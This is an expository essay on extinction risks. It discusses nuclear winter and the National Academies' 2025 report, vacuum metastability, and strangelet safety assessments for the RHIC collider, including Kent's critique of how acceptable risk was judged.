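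*What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* treats the familiar version as an oversimplified, extreme case of what Carter described in 1983. Mogensen, in *Doomsday rings twice*, starts from Carl Sagan's view that humanity has only now become able to destroy itself, and also to secure its future by spreading to other planets. Some defenders of the self-indication assumption argue that every alternative to it leads to the doomsday argument or to something stranger, and that the presumptuous philosopher is not a serious problem for it. Philosophers still disagree about whether birth rank should change anyone's estimate of the risk. Olum thinks it should not, but he still urges people to reduce the dangers, even if they are no larger than they first appear.

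## Nuclear war and physics experiments as causes of extinction

In his 1996 newspaper article, Leslie began his case for a starting figure of 5 per cent with nuclear war. He wrote that the bombs remained after the Soviet Union collapsed, that accidental war might be a greater danger than ever, and that nuclear weapons were spreading even to poor nations. Reactors worried him much less. He mentioned the Chernobyl accident only as a case of pollution, adding that the Soviet bomb programme had already done as much damage as 20 Chernobyls. He thought the gases that attack the ozone layer were far more threatening.

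### How a nuclear war could cool the climate

Warheads cannot hit every inhabited place, so a war that killed everyone would have to do so mainly through its after-effects. Researchers in the 1980s warned of one such effect, a "nuclear winter" in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight around the world. The US Congress asked for a new review of the evidence, and the resulting report, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), follows the process from the explosion to its effect on harvests.

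The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites material kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings and starts more fires. Given enough fuel and the right weather, the fires merge into a firestorm, and its column of hot air lifts soot high into the atmosphere. Rain and settling remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. But in the stratosphere the air grows warmer with height, which suppresses vertical mixing, so soot can stay there for years and spread around the globe.

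The soot blocks sunlight from the surface. Land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, and some of the cooling could last for decades after the smoke has cleared. Rainfall begins to change within about two weeks. Crops and livestock then produce less, including in countries that took no part in the war. Smoke and nitrogen oxides would also damage the ozone layer and let in more ultraviolet light. Leslie feared the same harm from industrial gases, especially to ocean plankton.

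The size of the cooling effect is very uncertain. The National Academies' committee proposed that future studies model four wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than today's stockpiles could supply. Some also assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. A smaller war would make less smoke, but the cooling might not shrink in proportion, because extra smoke blocks little more light once the smoke is thick enough.

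It is uncertain how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce, and how much of that soot would wash out in rain before reaching the stratosphere. The behaviour of governments, markets and hungry people is even harder to predict, and the uncertainty grows at each step. The committee did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout, and did not link any of the four wars it considered to a particular outcome. Its work therefore gives no probability that a nuclear war would kill everyone. According to Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), scientists remain divided about the climate effects.

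When the committee presented its findings, it asked researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects of nuclear war*. That is sensible advice for planners, but a study of extinction has to consider extreme cases. A few ruined harvests could starve huge numbers of people. To kill everyone, the cold would have to outlast the stored food, the fisheries and the remaining farmland in every region where people live. The evidence does not rule this out, but it much more strongly supports a catastrophe with survivors.

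Leslie later put more weight on disease. In *'Doom soon' scenarios* (2002), he examined pollution, biological warfare and a physics accident. He judged biological warfare the most likely cause of early extinction, writing that germs could become "the poor man's atomic bomb".

### Vacuum metastability

An accident in a physics experiment could, in theory, leave no survivors. Leslie described two such accidents in 1996, one of which depends on the nature of empty space. Most physicists think space contains scalar fields, which have a strength at every point but no direction, so nothing like a compass needle reveals them. Leslie compared people to fish on the ocean floor, which cannot know about water pressure because it is the same wherever they swim. Scalar fields determine the properties of every atom.

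A field tends to settle where its energy is low, as a ball rolls downhill. If the field has reached its lowest possible energy, space is stable. But the field may be in a local minimum, like a ball resting in a hollow on a hillside. Space would then be metastable, meaning it would stay as it is until something pushed the field over the rim of the hollow, towards a lower energy.

A sufficiently violent particle collision might push the field into its lower-energy state within a tiny region. The energy released would push the neighbouring region into the same state, creating a bubble that grew at nearly the speed of light. Inside it, particles would have different masses and forces, and ordinary chemistry would be impossible. Spreading to other planets might save humanity from a nuclear war, but not from such a bubble. Leslie imagined space colonists congratulating themselves on having escaped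 a polluted Earth, then seeing the bubble a few seconds before it reached them.

Piet Hut and Martin Rees examined the danger in *Nature* in 1983. Ćirković lists their paper as the first to mention that an experiment might set off the change. They were prompted by the proposal for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State that smashes gold nuclei together. Hut and Rees answered with the cosmic-ray argument. Cosmic rays are fast particles, including heavy nuclei, that have been colliding with one another throughout the history of the universe. If one of these collisions had started a bubble anywhere from which light has had time to reach the Earth, the bubble would have reached us too.

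Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, a safety study that Brookhaven's director commissioned, brought the calculation up to date. About 10^47 collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC's energies have taken place in that region of space and time. RHIC would make about 2 × 10^11 collisions in ten years, which gives an upper limit on the risk:

2 × 10^11 ÷ 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36

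RHIC uses gold, which is about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Since both colliding nuclei must be gold, the number of natural gold collisions falls by a factor of 10 billion and the limit rises to 2 × 10^−26, which is still tiny.

The anthropic principle weakens this argument. Nobody can live in a region that a bubble has swept through, so observers would see an undamaged past however often bubbles formed elsewhere. Our survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than these figures suggest, though this is no reason to expect a disaster.

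Leslie accepted Hut and Rees's cosmic-ray argument for existing machines. In 2002 he thought that accelerators fell short of the most energetic cosmic-ray collisions by a factor of perhaps several million, so a disaster could not begin "tomorrow or even during the next decade". He worried about machines that would go beyond anything in nature. He cited the physicist Steven Weinberg, who had written of using laser beams to give single particles the Planck energy, roughly the chemical energy in a full tank of petrol. Hut and Rees's argument covers proton collisions only up to about 10^8 trillion electronvolts. The Planck energy is some 100 million times higher, so cosmic rays give no evidence that collisions at that energy would be safe.

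Leslie suspected that the only way to prove such energies safe was to run the experiments that might be dangerous. Rees had written that caution should be urged, "if not enforced", and Leslie favoured enforcement.

*Vacuum Decay*, a 2025 survey of physicists, gives some idea of how seriously to take this. Twenty people replied, 19 per cent of those asked, and 17 of the 20 had published on the subject. On average they gave a 46 per cent chance that space is metastable, but their answers varied widely. Seven answered between 0 and 10 per cent, seven between 70 and 95, and six chose 50. Three of those six meant that nobody could make a definite prediction.

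Most of the disagreement concerns the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces. When extended to very high energies, it implies that space is metastable. Some respondents took this result as the best available guide, while others thought the theory would fail at much lower energies.

The next survey question was whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger the change if space is metastable. The average answer was 19 per cent, but 11 of the 20 respondents answered zero. The most common reason for answering zero was a version of the cosmic-ray argument, that the hot early universe or some natural event since would already have triggered the change. Five respondents answered 90 per cent or more, reasoning that a determined civilization can eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. They suggested artificial black holes or an accelerator as large as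 the Sun as possible triggers.

Among respondents who had published on the subject and rated their own answers highly, the average rose to 36 per cent. With so few people, that difference may be due to chance. The answers may also be too low, since some physicists refused to take part because they feared alarming headlines, and others may have given lower answers for the same reason.

The survey question assumed technology without limits, and the organizers say the results have no bearing on any current or planned experiment. Respondents who thought the change possible generally expected it to be hard even for a civilization with the resources of a galaxy. Their view is much less alarming than Leslie's 1996 remark that some physicists expected the necessary energies to be reached within two centuries. Vacuum metastability may matter for the distant future, but it adds little to the risk over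 the five centuries his estimate covered.

### Quark matter and the survival of the Moon

In Leslie's second physics accident, a small lump of quark matter changes whatever it touches into more of itself until it has consumed the Earth. Protons and neutrons consist of two light kinds of quark, called up and down. In 1984 the physicist Edward Witten suggested that matter that also contains many of the heavier strange quarks might have less energy than ordinary nuclei. Nuclei would not turn into this strange matter by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change at once. But a small piece of it, called a "strangelet", might convert other matter on contact.

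The danger depends on the strangelet's electric charge. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, which are also positive, and be harmless. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb part of it, becoming positive. If its most stable state were negative, it would then capture electrons until it was negative again and could absorb part of another nucleus. Jaffe and colleagues found no absolute barrier to this growth. Leslie acknowledged the general view that quark matter would repel ordinary matter, but added that "nobody can yet be sure".

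Strange matter could cause a disaster at RHIC only if it were stable in bulk, small pieces of it lasted long enough to do harm, their most stable charge were negative, and the collisions produced them. Jaffe and colleagues thought each of these unlikely. Small pieces would probably be too unstable to last, just as small nuclei are less stable than iron. Strangelets are also cold and dense, so they are unlikely to form in such hot collisions. Even a model that deliberately exaggerated the chances predicted only one negative strangelet of a typical size in 10^46 collisions. Most models also made strangelets less likely at RHIC than at older, less powerful machines, where searches had found none.

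Another cosmic-ray argument is that cosmic rays strike the Earth constantly, so if they could make dangerous quark matter, the Earth should already have been destroyed. Leslie objected that they would make only minuscule lumps of it, in the upper atmosphere, where the lumps might decay before they touched enough matter to grow. Jaffe and colleagues also did not rely on the atmosphere, but their reason was that collisions with the light nuclei in air are a poor way to make strange matter.

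They turned to the Moon, which has no such atmosphere and has iron in its surface. Over five billion years, iron nuclei from space have struck iron nuclei there about 10^28 times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator, and the Moon is still made of rock. A strangelet that formed at rest in the lunar soil would be surrounded by matter and have as much time to react as one made at RHIC, so Leslie's objection does not apply to the Moon. The lunar argument also avoids the weakness in the vacuum argument, since people on Earth could have lived to see the Moon destroyed.

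A more serious problem is the speed of any strangelet produced. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so whatever forms usually continues into the soil, where further collisions may break it apart. At RHIC, two beams collide head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) assumed as a precaution that strangelets form only in this way, in which case the Moon's survival sets no useful limit on the risk.

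Dar and colleagues used the rate of supernovae to estimate the risk from RHIC. Cosmic rays also collide head-on in space, and the clouds that form new stars would sweep up any slow strangelets left behind. A strangelet would then convert its star to strange matter in an explosion resembling a supernova. Because a galaxy has only a few supernovae in a thousand years, they calculated that the risk over RHIC's lifetime was below 2 × 10^−8.

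Leslie's point about decay applies to this argument. A strangelet that lasted a little longer than a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest at RHIC and start to grow, while one made in space would decay long before a star formed around it. Jaffe and colleagues concede that if strangelets formed only at rest and decayed in this way, neither the Moon nor the stars would set a limit. They consider this combination contrived and point out that it would not make strangelets easier to produce. Their case for safety rests mainly on theory. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) raises further possible flaws in the limits from the Moon and the stars, but accepts that these do not affect the theoretical arguments.

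### How small a risk is small enough

Physicists had faced a similar question before the first atomic bomb test, when some at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton reportedly said later that he would have stopped the work if the chance of a global catastrophe had been more than three in a million. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, that threshold equals an expected loss of about 7,000 lives. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no calculation that could have produced such a figure. The Los Alamos analysis contained strong physical reasons why the reaction could not spread, but no probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought Compton had made the number up.

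Kent mainly criticized how the RHIC studies judged risk. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study, public concern about the collider had spread through the press in 1999, even though Frank Wilczek, later one of the safety study's four authors, had called a strangelet disaster "not plausible". The first version of the safety study gave several limits on the risk based on the Moon. One put the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth at no more than one in 10,000, and the study said this left "a comfortable margin of error".

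Dar and colleagues made a comparable mistake. They wrote that their limit made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but a risk of 2 × 10^−8 per decade adds up to one expected catastrophe over those 50 million decades.

Kent restated the limits as expected deaths, using a world population of six billion. The limit of 2 × 10^−8 allows up to 120, and the most cautious limit in the revised safety study, 10^−5, allows up to 60,000. He then estimated that, even giving no weight to future lives, a risk consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards would be about 10^−15 a year, some two million times stricter than the limit from the stars.

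Kent stated that these figures are upper limits on the risk. The Moon's survival rules out risks above a certain size, but it doesn't show that the real risk is close to that size. Kent argued that the evidence from the Moon and the stars could not justify the reassurance that scientists had drawn from it. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous, and he reported that physicists generally found the theoretical case against strangelets convincing. The collider later ran safely, but that does not refute his argument, because a machine with a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth would very probably have run safely too.

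After Kent criticized them, Jaffe and colleagues removed the comforting descriptions and stated that they did not attempt to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had allowed the experiments to go ahead partly because of the first version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to it. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, quotes the new wording alongside Kent's account of the change.

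Kent's standard is open to dispute, since Johnson notes that agencies sometimes accept considerably higher risks when they think the benefits are large enough. But a collider mainly benefits science, while its risk, however small, would fall on everyone. The question soon came up again at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Dar and colleagues had also considered the heavy-ion experiment planned for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and according to Kent, even they thought their risk limits for it were inadequate. CERN's 2008 safety review again relied heavily on cosmic rays and concluded that the machine was safe.

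Kent wanted governments and scientists to agree on acceptable risk limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and people with no stake in the experiment to check whether it met them. For the future accelerators Leslie feared, this procedure would work better than the cosmic-ray argument, which does not hold at such high energies.
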